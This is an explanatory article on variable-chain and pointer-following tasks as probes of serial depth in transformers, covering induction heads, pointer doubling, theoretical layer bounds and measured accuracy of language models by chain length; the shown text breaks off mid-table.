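# Variable Chains and Pointer Following as Tests of Serial Depth in Transformers

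## What a chain of assignments asks of a transformer

A variable chain is a series of assignments in which each variable takes its value from another, until the last one is assigned a number. Pointer following is the more general task, in which each item in a list refers to another and the solver follows the references until they run out. A few lines of ordinary code can do this for chains of any length. Researchers give such chains to language models to study their serial depth, the length of the longest run of computation steps in which each step depends on the one before. If a model must answer immediately, without writing any intermediate steps, it has to follow the whole chain inside the network, so the longest chain it can resolve is evidence about its serial depth.

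Here is a small program of the kind in question:

```
m = 2
j = m
t = 8
b = j
w = j
w?
```

The last assignment gives w the value of j, the second gives j the value of m, and the first gives m the value 2, so the answer is 2. Finding it takes three lookups, or hops (w to j, j to m, and m to 2), so the chain length, written k, is 3. The 2 at the end is the root value. The line t = 8 is a distractor chain, one that does not lead from the query to its answer. The line b = j is also a distractor, although it joins the queried chain halfway and b also equals 2. The program is a test because no line mentions both w and 2, which are connected only through j and m.

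### Layers, positions and the limit on steps

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which in the program above are single letters, digits and signs, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token's position. That vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the view of it that most later work uses: a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as

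h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Nothing in the formula erases the old contents. Each layer puts something on top.

Of the two added terms, the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately, while attention moves information between positions using several heads in parallel. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query (distinct from the question in the prompt), a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. Attention performs the hops because each hop carries information from one line of the program to another.

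Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The token m on the second line can receive the 2 from the first line, but the computation at the 2 cannot use a later question about w.

A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and produces one output token. Every head in a layer works from the previous layer's output vectors, so one head's output can affect another head only in a later layer. A twelve-layer model can therefore perform at most twelve attention steps in sequence, regardless of prompt length, because the positions added by a longer prompt are processed in parallel.

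Writing out the steps in a chain of thought changes this. When a model writes "w is j, j is m", each written token goes back in at the first layer, so the next forward pass starts from a result the model has already computed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats the tokens a model emits as readable points in the computation and defines opaque serial depth as the greatest depth between such points. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed a version that can be computed from a model's design before training. They found that across open-weight models it follows the layer count closely, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. Chain tests instead measure how much of the available depth a trained model uses, which requires a no-reasoning condition where the model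 must answer immediately.

### One lookup, then two

The best-understood lookup mechanism in transformers is the induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely as output. The rule works for any A and B, so the head can serve as a general lookup and not just as a store of memorised pairs.

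Even this single lookup takes two layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies the identity of each token into the position after it, so B's position now records that A came before it. An induction head in a later layer attends from the second A to the position with that record and copies B. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain that one layer is not enough because B and the second A initially share no information that attention could use to match them. Olsson and colleagues have causal evidence that trained small attention-only models work this way, but their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

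In an assignment program, an equals sign separates each name from its value, so the early head must attend two tokens back instead of one, but the mechanism is otherwise the same. After the first layer, the 2 carries the note "m", the m on the second line carries "j", and the j on the last assignment line carries "w". In the second layer, the final position, which holds w, attends to the token carrying the note "w" and copies j.

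For the next hop, the final position has to search for the note "j". It can't do this in the second layer, because at the start of that layer it held w and nothing about j. So the hop from j to m has to happen in the third layer, and the hop from m to 2 in the fourth. This is sequential lookup, in which each hop uses the result of the one before. Other positions can do their own lookups in parallel, so not every chain needs a layer per hop. If those lookups are used well, the number of layers can grow as slowly as the logarithm of k.

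### Five families of task

Assignment programs come closest to pure lookup. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, generated 500,000 of them, each with sixteen assignments and a final line naming the variable to resolve. The chains are one to four hops long, a length the paper calls referential depth. The task requires only following references and ignoring the lines outside the chain.

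The k-hop induction task drops the equals signs and chains induction lookups directly. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines it with a map find(i), which returns the latest position j, no later than i, whose preceding token equals the token at i. The k-hop answer is the token at the position reached by applying find k times, starting from the end of the string. In the paper's example, baebcabebdea, the a before the final one is followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. The previous occurrence of that b is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. There is no earlier c, so the three-hop answer is a blank symbol. Because letters recur, lookups must pick the most recent of several matches, which is never necessary in an assignment program with one definition per variable.

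LEGO, short for Learning Equality and Group Operations, attaches an operation to every hop. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple version in which the prompt reads a=+1; b=-a; e=+b; d=-f; c=+d; f=+e. Resolving c requires following the references back to a and tracking two changes of sign. The operations can be much harder than a sign change. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) treats LEGO as state tracking, in which a series of actions changes a starting state. When the actions are arbitrary permutations of five or more objects, no transformer with a constant number of layers can compute the end state without writing out steps, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits. The difficulty comes from the permutations, so a failure on such a task is weak evidence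 about lookup.

Family-relation stories express the chain in English. In a two-hop story from *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to supply "daughter", which does not appear in the story. A hop here includes a small inference from knowledge of kinship (a son's sister is a daughter).

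In graph tasks, the prompt lists the edges of a network and asks about nodes a given distance away. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) uses random graphs in which a node has three neighbours on average, and asks, for instance, for one node exactly k hops from a start node. Because paths branch and the model must rule out shorter routes, the task is closer to search than to lookup. The benchmark also includes chains of real Wikidata facts under invented names, which are much more like assignment programs because each step has a single correct continuation. Two hops in a graph take a different amount of work from two hops in an assignment program, so hop counts are not directly comparable between them.

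### What decides the meaning of a score

Within a family, too, the designer's choices affect what a correct answer is evidence of. The table sets out the main ones.

| Task | Order of the lines | Distractors | Answer, and rate for a blind guess | Where the question stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment programs (Wu and colleagues) | Each variable defined before use | At least 12 of 16 lines | One digit, 10% | After the chain |
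| k-hop strings (Sanford and colleagues) | Every hop leads leftward | The rest of the string | One of four letters, about 25% | Every position needs an answer |
| LEGO, simplest version (Zhang and colleagues) | Random | None | +1 or −1, 50% | None: the model reports every variable |
| Family stories (Curth and colleagues) | Along the chain in the published examples | None | One of 14 words, 7% | After the chain |
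| Random graphs (Detkov and colleagues) | Edges have no chain order | The rest of the graph | Yes or no, 50%; other forms vary | After the edges |

Line order matters because of the causal mask. If every variable is defined before it is used, the last position of each line can fetch that line's value immediately. If w = j comes before the definition of j, the value is not yet available there, and a later position must make the connection. Zhang and colleagues could shuffle their clauses without this problem because they trained BERT and ALBERT, which have no causal mask. Line order can also create a shortcut, a rule that often gives the right answer without following the chain. The sampling procedure of Wu and colleagues creates one because it tends to put the root values of long chains near the top.

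A prompt with no distractors is even riskier. If an assignment program contained only the queried chain, it would contain only one number, and a model could score 100% at any chain length by copying it. The kind of distractor matters as well as how many there are. Detkov and colleagues mix sixteen decoy chains into their Wikidata prompts and build them from the same relations as the real one, so that a prompt asking for someone's birth year contains more than one year. Curth and colleagues left distractors out so that only the length of the chain would make a story hard, which is reasonable when the answer is a word that doesn't appear in the story.

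A single-token answer keeps the computation inside one forward pass. An answer of several tokens gives the model several passes, and the tokens it has already written can help it produce the rest. Curth and colleagues dropped the in-law relations because most models split those words into several tokens. One of the ImplicitHop questions asks for every node two hops away, so the computation isn't confined to one pass even with reasoning switched off.

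The blind-guess rates in the table are only lower bounds on what a model can score without following the chain. A model that has learned only to name a number that occurs in the prompt would be right half the time on the six-line program above, which contains just 2 and 8. In the family stories, a first name usually reveals the person's sex, which cuts fourteen candidates to seven. A score of 50% on a three-hop question can therefore be good evidence that a model follows the chain or no evidence at all, depending on how many candidates remain after such shortcuts.

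The task is also harder when the question comes last, as it usually does, because the model processes every line before the prompt specifies which variable to evaluate. It can either resolve all the lines in advance or resolve the whole chain in the last few positions, after the question. When the question comes first, the model can use it at every later position, so results from prompts that end with the question may not carry over to prompts that start with it.

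### Two ways of looking inside

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model follows the chain or has found a shortcut. Researchers often use two methods to inspect the layers, and these methods support different conclusions.

Activation patching intervenes on a model's internal vectors to find which ones carry the root value towards the output. The experimenter runs the model on the six-line program and on a copy in which m = 2 has become m = 5, saving the internal vectors from both runs. The experimenter then runs the original again, but replaces the vector at one layer and position with its counterpart from the changed copy. If the answer changes from 2 to 5, that vector was carrying the root value towards the output. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the value travels, which is how Wu and colleagues made their maps. According to Curth and colleagues, an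 effect at the altered word means that the information has not yet moved on, or that the final position will read it directly from there. An effect at the final position, some layers before the end, means that the information has already arrived.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of copying matters. Copying a vector from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If an answer needs two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one spoils the result. If the components are substitutes, restoring either one is enough, and breaking only one does no harm. Real models do contain backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one. A patch also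 reveals only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Changing the root value shows the route the number took, but it would also show a route if the model had used a shortcut and copied the number straight from the first line. To learn whether the model used the link from w to j, an experimenter has to change that link, for example to w = t. The results do not cover prompts unlike the ones in the experiment, and Barez and colleagues estimate that the circuits researchers assemble from such patches typically account for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

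The logit lens reads a model's internal vectors without changing them. A transformer scores every possible next token by multiplying its last layer's vector by a fixed matrix, and the lens applies the same matrix to the vector from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. On the six-line program, the lens might show the final position favouring j, then m, then 2, which would suggest sequential lookup at that position. The absence of this sequence would be only weak evidence against sequential lookup, because other positions may have done the intermediate hops, or the vector may hold j in a form that the output matrix does not pick up. The lens is especially unreliable in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the top-ranked tokens hard to trust. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's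 final prediction, so it tends to skip over intermediate results even more than the plain lens does. A token that either lens does bring up may also play no part in producing the answer, since the lens shows that information can be recovered from a vector, not that any later layer uses it.

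## How many layers a chain needs in theory

A transformer that follows a chain one hop at a time needs k + 1 layers for k hops: one to attach each name to the value beside it, and one for every lookup. Sanford and colleagues proved that about log₂ k layers are enough, and that small transformers probably can't manage with many fewer. For the k-hop induction task from the previous section, on a string of tokens X_1 X_2 … X_N, their definitions are:

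find^1(i) = max({0} ∪ {j ≤ i : X_{j−1} = X_i})

find^k(i) = find^1(find^{k−1}(i))

hop_k(X)_i = X_{find^k(i)}, or a blank if find^k(i) = 0

In the string acbabcb, the hops start from the final b, at position 7. The most recent earlier b is at position 5, so find^1(7) = 6 and the one-hop answer is c. The earlier c is at position 2, so find^2(7) = 3 and the two-hop answer is b. No b appears before position 3, so the three-hop answer is blank.

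### Pointer doubling on an eight-hop chain

A program might start with a = 7, continue with b = a, c = b and so on up to h = g, and end with a query for h. The answer is eight hops away. Without its equals signs, the program is the string a7bacbdcedfegfhgh.

In the first two layers, every position performs the induction lookup described in the previous section. It stores the token before it, then finds the most recent position whose stored token matches its own token. This gives every position a link one hop long before any of the computation depends on the question.

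From the third layer on, each position attends to the far end of its own link without having to search for it, and copies the link stored there. Joining the two links doubles the number of hops covered, from one to two, then to four, then to all eight. The table shows what is at the end of the link for each value token and for the h in the question.

| After layer | Link length | 7 | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h (question) |
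|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | 7 | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
| 3 | 2 | – | – | 7 | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| 4 | 4 | – | – | – | – | 7 | a | b | c | d |
| 5 | 8 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 7 |

The last column skips most of the chain. A logit lens on the final position of such a model might show g, f, d and then 7, whereas with sequential lookup it would show every letter in turn.

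A simple attention head can attend to a position by its number. Sanford and colleagues place the N positions around a circle and use the target's angle as the query and each position's own angle as its key. The matching position scores 1 and every other position scores at most cos(2π/N). This gap is of order 1/N², so on the order of log N bits of precision are enough to distinguish the match. The construction uses one head per layer and a width that does not grow with the prompt. It assumes that the MLPs can compute any function at each position, which overstates what real MLPs can do.

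After L layers, each link spans 2^{L−2} hops, so a chain of k hops needs log₂ k + 2 layers when k is a power of two. The theorem states ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 for every k, with the logarithm rounded down. When k is not a power of two, this seems one layer too few. Three layers give two-hop links, and the printed proof reaches three hops only by adding a link half as long as it should be. In an assignment program, the missing hop is easy to recover because each name has a single definition. After the second layer, the question's h holds g. In the third layer, it can search for the note "g" instead of going to a position by number. The search lands on f, which is two hops from h and already holds e. Three layers therefore cover three hops, and repeating the method covers 2^{L−1} − 1 hops in L layers, as the theorem states.

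Eight hops therefore take five layers instead of nine, and 1,024 hops take 12 instead of 1,025. The methods need the same number of layers for one or two hops, so experiments on chains that short can't distinguish them by depth.

### Line order and the causal mask

Doubling works on this program because every definition comes before its use. Suppose the lines are reversed, running from h = g and g = f down to a = 7, with the question still last. The causal mask then hides the second line from the g on the first line, so that g cannot retrieve its definition. Read as a k-hop string, the reversed program has a one-hop answer, g, and only blanks for further hops, so the doubling theorem does not cover it.

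Sequential lookup still works, whatever order the lines are in. The last position can attend to the whole program, so it can fetch g, then f, then e, and reach 7 in nine layers.

Doubling can also work, if the links point the other way and each value collects the names that lead to it:

- After the first layer, the 7 carries the note "a".
- In the second layer, the 7 attends to the a in b = a and picks up b.
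- In the third, it attends to the b in c = b, which has meanwhile picked up d in the same way, so the 7 now holds d.
- In the fourth, it attends to the d in e = d, which by then holds h.
- In the fifth, the h of the question attends to the number that holds h, and copies 7.

That again takes five layers, but only if every variable has a single use. Each name has one definition but can be used any number of times. The six-line program from the previous section, reversed, reads w = j, b = j, t = 8, j = m, m = 2, w?. When the m in j = m attends back to the uses of j, there are two, in the definitions of w and b. If the model keeps only the more recent name, b, it can't answer the question about w. If it keeps both, the list of names can grow with every hop until it no longer fits in the vector. A model could then fall back on one hop per layer at the final position. So a distractor that branches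 off the queried chain can make doubling fail when definitions come last, though it is harmless when they come first.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves unconditionally that the causal mask can make a chain harder to follow even when the tables are in a favourable order. In its task, sequential function composition, the prompt lists L functions as tables, and each step looks up the previous result together with a new key: i_1 = f_1(w_1), then i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), and so on. The table for the last step comes first, much as the root value comes first in a program that defines variables before using them. The keys w_1, …, w_L come at the end. Positions inside the tables therefore cannot join two steps in advance, because which entries belong together depends on keys that the mask hides from them.

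A small transformer can solve this task with L + 1 layers, but not with L layers unless its size grows as a power of the prompt length n. Without the mask, the table positions can read the keys and combine steps in parallel, so on the order of log L layers are enough. These results are consistent with the doubling theorem because, in the k-hop task, everything that determines a link lies to its left.

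The proof treats the blocks of the prompt as players in a conversation with one exchange per layer. Later blocks send questions to earlier ones and receive short replies, but the mask prevents the earlier blocks from retaining anything the later ones sent. Chen and colleagues find, layer by layer, large families of possible tables that produce identical replies. After L layers, the replies are still consistent with tables that have different answers. The argument depends on the mask, and they explain that a comparable bound for transformers without a mask would settle long-open questions about circuits.

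The bound does not rule out any particular model, though. It excludes L-layer transformers for which the product of heads, head width and bits of precision is at most n^{2^{−4L}}. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for a million tokens the limit is about 1.06, and every transformer's product is larger than that. The theorem shows only how the requirement grows as prompts get longer without limit.

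### Why fewer layers are probably not enough

The k-hop task has no late keys, so ruling out a method faster than doubling takes a different argument. Sanford and colleagues get their lower bound by comparing a transformer with a cluster of computers. In massively parallel computation (MPC), a standard model of such clusters, many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, a machine does any amount of computing on what it holds, then sends and receives messages that must fit in its memory. An algorithm is measured only by how many rounds it takes. A transformer layer is similar to a round if the computation at each position is not counted and attention moves the information between positions.

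A cluster of machines can simulate a transformer. Each token gets a machine, each pair of tokens gets another to compute its attention score, and other machines, arranged in trees, distribute the vectors and add up the weighted sums. For an input of N tokens, if width times heads stays below N^δ for some δ less than 1, the cluster can run an L-layer transformer in a constant multiple of L rounds, using about N² machines. A problem that needs many rounds on such a cluster therefore needs many layers in such a transformer.

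The one-versus-two-cycle problem is to tell a single cycle of n nodes from two separate cycles of n/2 nodes, given the edges in no particular order. Under the conjecture of the same name, this takes at least on the order of log n rounds when each machine's memory is well below n and the number of machines is at most polynomial in n.

Writing the graph as a string connects the graph problem to hops. Each edge becomes a block of nine tokens in which two hops lead from either end of the edge to the other. Hops only go left, but the next edge of the cycle may be anywhere in the list of edges, so the string repeats the whole list k/2 times so that a copy of the next edge is always further left. For a graph with k nodes, k hops from node 1 walk along k/2 edges. This walk ends back at node 1 if the graph has two cycles and on the far side of the cycle if it has one, so a transformer that computes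 k hops can tell the two graphs apart.

If the conjecture is true, a transformer that computes k hops therefore needs a number of layers at least proportional to log k. The argument requires the chain length to grow as a power of the prompt length, but no faster than its square root, and width times heads to stay below k^{1−ε} for some fixed ε above zero. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer and a width of 768, which multiply to 9,216. Even ignoring the unknown constants, the argument would apply to it only on chains of more than 9,216 hops, for which the repeated edge list would be over 380 million tokens long. The theorem therefore gives no minimum depth for a ten-hop chain in an ordinary model.

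The cycle conjecture had no known refutation in late 2026. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported that OpenAI's models disproved another standard hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October. That hypothesis is about computing time, which MPC does not limit, so disproving it does not refute the cycle conjecture. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, described the cycle conjecture as widely believed. A proof is probably far off, since MPC bounds of this kind face the same barriers as circuit bounds. A refutation would have wide effects, because the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some problem solvable in logarithmic memory needs at least logarithmically many rounds, according to *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025). Pointer doubling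 would still work if the conjecture were refuted, but we would lose the main reason to think it is close to the best possible.

Conversely, a transformer can carry out an R-round MPC algorithm in R + 1 layers, though it needs extra width. Using known connectivity algorithms, it can therefore find the connected components of a graph in O(log D) layers when no component has a diameter above D. So in principle, graph tasks also allow far more steps than layers.

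### Architectures that lose the doubling

Doubling requires that every position can attend exactly to any earlier one. Designs that reduce the computation needed for attention often lose this ability, and Sanford and colleagues proved how this limits them, without using the cycle conjecture. A recurrent network reads the string from left to right and carries a state of fixed size. To solve k-hop, it needs either at least k layers or a state of width at least on the order of N/k⁶. The result covers Mamba, a recent design that runs as a recurrent network when it produces text. Intuitively, the state has to summarise all the links before the network can identify which one is needed.

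Performer, which replaces the table of attention scores with a low-rank approximation, similarly needs either k layers or great size, as does Longformer, which restricts most attention to a sliding window. These bounds are weak for moderate chains because the factor k⁶ is already a million at ten hops, so they constrain models only on extremely long prompts.

Some efficient forms of attention avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues studied approximate nearest neighbour attention (ANNA), which hashes queries and keys into buckets and compares only those in the same bucket. This suits k-hop because each hop needs only one key that matches the query, which a nearest-neighbour search can find. They proved that ANNA solves k-hop with on the order of log k layers, though with a width that grows slowly with prompt length, and that the conditional lower bound also applies to it. In experiments they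 tested only a single hop, where a two-layer model trained with softmax attention and then converted to ANNA reached an error of about 10%.

A transformer can also write out steps instead of using more layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with a chain of thought needs at least k written tokens to solve k-hop, unless the model is very large, and that a number of tokens proportional to k is enough. Each written token therefore adds about one hop in a one-layer model, while an extra layer in a deep model can double the number of hops it can follow. They left open what happens when a model with several layers also writes out steps.

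### One layer without any conjecture

The proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) starts with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits. Bob has a number between 1 and k and wants to know the bit at that position in Alice's list. Only Alice may send a message, and since Bob's number could point to any bit in the list, her message must contain at least k bits.

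Alice and Bob could together write a string with Alice's bits in every second place. Each bit has a 0 before it, except the one Bob wants, where Bob puts a question mark instead. The string ends with another question mark. A transformer that does induction outputs the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants, so it solves Bob's problem.

With a one-layer transformer, Alice could send Bob a short message. At the last position, each head computes a weighted average, which splits into a sum over Alice's tokens and a sum over Bob's, so Alice needs to send only her subtotals. For h heads, width m and p bits of precision, her message is a constant times h·m·p bits long, so h·m·p must grow in proportion to the length of the string. This argument doesn't work for a two-layer model, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions also contain information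 from Bob's. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about log n bits of precision.

The earlier *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) reached a similar result for composing two functions in one layer, which also holds only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. With 12 heads (h), a width of 768 (m) and 16-bit numbers (p), h·m·p is 147,456, so the induction bound does not rule out a single layer of that size handling a prompt of a few thousand tokens.

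A newer bound, proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026), has no such loophole. One attention layer with k heads and no MLP cannot solve the (k + 1)-hop task, however wide it is and however precise its numbers. The case of one head and two hops shows why. For two bits x and y, the string consists of a, x, b, the opposite of x, a question mark, a if y is 0 or b if y is 1, and another question mark. With x = 1 and y = 1 the string is a1b0?b?. The first hop from the last question mark leads to b and the second to 0. In general, the two-hop answer is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

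A single head outputs 0 if a fraction with a positive denominator is at least zero, and 1 if it is negative. The fraction's numerator, s(x, y), is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends on at most one of the two bits x and y, so s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0). A correct head would need the left side to be at least zero and the right side to be negative, which is impossible. With k heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator gives products that each involve at most k bits, and the same cancellation rules out an answer that depends on k + 1 bits.

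This bound gives a specific number of hops for a given number of heads, on strings of only 4k + 3 tokens. But it does not cover models with a second layer, or with one layer followed by an MLP, so it does not transfer to language models. It may also be far from tight, since the best known one-layer constructions use a number of heads that grows exponentially with the number of hops.

### Depth against chain length in trained models

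Training may not find a construction even if one exists, so Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on the task. The models had two to six layers, four heads per layer and a width of 128. Each input was 100 tokens long and began with a number k between 0 and 16, followed by random letters from an alphabet of four. Training ran for 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings per step. The error rate counts only positions where the right answer is not blank.

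| Layers | Parameters | Longest chain with low error | Longest chain at one hop per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413,440 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 611,712 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 809,984 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,008,256 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 1,206,528 | 16 | 5 |

Each added layer doubled the length of chain the model could follow, up to the longest chain in the test. These limits match doubling by position, 2^{L−2}, not the slightly longer chains that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 would allow. For instance, the three-layer model had an error below 1% at one and two hops, but the error rose quickly from three hops onward.

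Increasing width also helped, but it took many more parameters than adding layers. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer. In the four-layer model, this doubling raised the parameter count from about 0.8 million to 3.2 million, while a fifth layer raised it only to 1 million.

The shallow models still did better than chance beyond their limits. At sixteen hops, the four-layer model got 39% of tokens right, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Sanford and colleagues suggest that a width greater than the length of the string lets a model keep many earlier tokens in one vector, and that hops in a random string of four letters are usually short. That width also puts these models outside the conditions of the lower bound, so the match between the training runs and the theorem is encouraging but does not test the bound.

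The attention patterns fit the construction too. In the doubling construction for sixteen hops, heads in layers 2 to 6 attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops back. In the six-layer model, the attention of the heads that Sanford and colleagues picked out best matched 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back. They measured how well attention matched these targets but did not intervene on the heads, so this evidence for doubling is correlational.

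Models trained on 3,000 fixed strings did almost as well as models that saw new strings at every step. With 1,000 strings, most models overfitted and none learned to double. The six-layer model still learned three hops, apparently with one-hop heads in layers 4, 5 and 6, although it had more than enough layers for doubling. The content of the training data can matter as much as the amount. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a proof by Ye, Fu, Jia and Sharan about a simplified transformer that can decide connectivity in graphs of diameter up to 3^L with L layers. Depending on the graphs in its training data, gradient descent finds either an algorithm that does this or a shortcut based on how many neighbours each node has.

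## How accuracy falls with chain length in language models

Sanford and colleagues' six-layer transformer learned to follow sixteen hops because they trained it only on that task. Large language models have many more layers but learn from general text. When they have to answer without writing any steps, most of them stop following the chain correctly somewhere between the second hop and the fifth.

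### Chains of facts and random graphs

Detkov and colleagues measured accuracy at different chain lengths in 15 open-weight models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. Their chain task uses invented names and sixteen distractor chains. It joins one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, using relations that have a single value, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth. They kept 200 chains of each length and excluded any in which Wikidata directly links two non-consecutive entities, because a model could use such a link to skip a hop.

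The detailed results cover three models: DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron. All three answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions, but their scores fell quickly on longer chains. Kimi, the best of the three on long chains, scored 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek fell to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

The same models did far worse on random graphs. On graphs of 50 to 60 nodes, the three models almost always named a direct neighbour of the start node correctly. They correctly named a node exactly two hops away in 9–40% of cases, and one exactly three hops away in 12–24%. When asked whether a given node was exactly three hops away, they scored 49–56%, which is about chance. The other twelve models followed the same pattern. Two further questions asked for the number of nodes at a given distance and for a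 full list of them. Those scores are harder to interpret because the models correctly counted even the direct neighbours, which are just one hop away, only 43–69% of the time.

Even the naming scores overstate the models' ability. In a random graph of this size, with three neighbours per node on average, about 8 nodes are exactly two hops from the start and about 14 are exactly three hops away. Picking any other node at random would therefore be right about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three. None of the three models did better than a random pick at three hops.

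A likely reason for the gap between the two tasks is that the graph question requires a search, with branches to explore and nearer nodes to reject. Detkov and colleagues did not test this interpretation. Rejecting nearer nodes is probably the smaller part of the problem. A model that picked any neighbour of the start, then any neighbour of that node, without checking either choice, would return to the start about a third of the time and reach another direct neighbour about 4% of the time. It would otherwise be right, so it would score about 65%. The models scored well below that, so they seem to have trouble with the branching itself. An attention head that finds three matching edges returns a weighted blend of three labels, which is a poor starting point for the next lookup. Graphs in which every node has a single outgoing edge would test this by removing the branches while keeping the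 format.

### Are the errors independent?

A drop in accuracy on longer chains is not by itself evidence of a limit on serial depth. If a model got each hop right with probability r and the errors were independent, its accuracy on k hops would be r^k, which also falls as k grows. Kimi's 99% accuracy at three hops would make r about 99.7%. Its accuracy at six hops would then be 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, but Kimi scored 29%.

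The share of chains a model actually follows is a little lower than its accuracy, because some correct answers are guesses. The prompt contains 17 chains, so a model that fails to follow a chain can pick one of the 17 chain ends and be right 1 time in 17, or 5.9%. If A is the observed accuracy, the share of chains the model followed is (17A − 1)/16.

| Hops | Kimi's accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Expected with independent errors | Chains lost at the added hop |
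|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 98.9% | 98.9% | – |
| 4 | 81% | 79.8% | 98.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 58% | 55.4% | 98.2% | 31% |
| 6 | 29% | 24.6% | 97.9% | 56% |

If errors were independent, the last column would stay the same from row to row, at under half a percent. Instead, about a fifth of the chains still intact fail at the fourth hop, and more than half of those still intact fail at the sixth. Sampling error can't explain this. With 200 chains, a true accuracy of about 96% at three hops is still plausible, but independent errors would then give 93% at six.

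The most obvious explanation for a drop like this is that the model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. A fixed limit of four hops would produce near-perfect scores up to four hops and chance-level scores from five onward. Kimi's accuracy instead falls gradually over three hops, as it would if the limit varied from one chain to another. If the limit does vary, Kimi stops after three hops on 19% of chains, after four on 24% and after five on 31%, and it completes all six on the remaining quarter.

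However, longer chains also come with larger prompts and longer questions. The distractor chains grow along with the queried one, so a three-hop prompt holds 51 facts and a six-hop prompt holds 102, and the six-hop question strings together twice as many relations. Each lookup may be less reliable in a more crowded prompt, but per-hop accuracy would have to fall from 99.6% to 79%, which seems a lot for a prompt of about a hundred short facts. Asking three-hop questions in the 102-fact prompts would show whether prompt size explains the drop.

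### Assignment chains in code

In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) used assignment programs to test thirteen base models, which had been trained only to continue text. Each program has three chains of equal length, with a noun such as "apple" at the root of each, and ends by printing one variable. Every line of a chain adds one hop. Jin and colleagues compared only the scores a model gives the three root values, so a random guess is right a third of the time. The table shows seven of the thirteen models. Reach is the longest chain that a model follows with at least 80% accuracy, interpolated between the tested lengths.

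| Model | Layers | 1 hop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 98% | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 99% | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 28% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 100% | 95% | 69% | 38% | 41% | 36% | 2.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 100% | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 34% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 100% | 98% | 83% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 3.1 |
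| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 100% | 94% | 94% | 69% | 48% | 34% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 36% | 3.6 |

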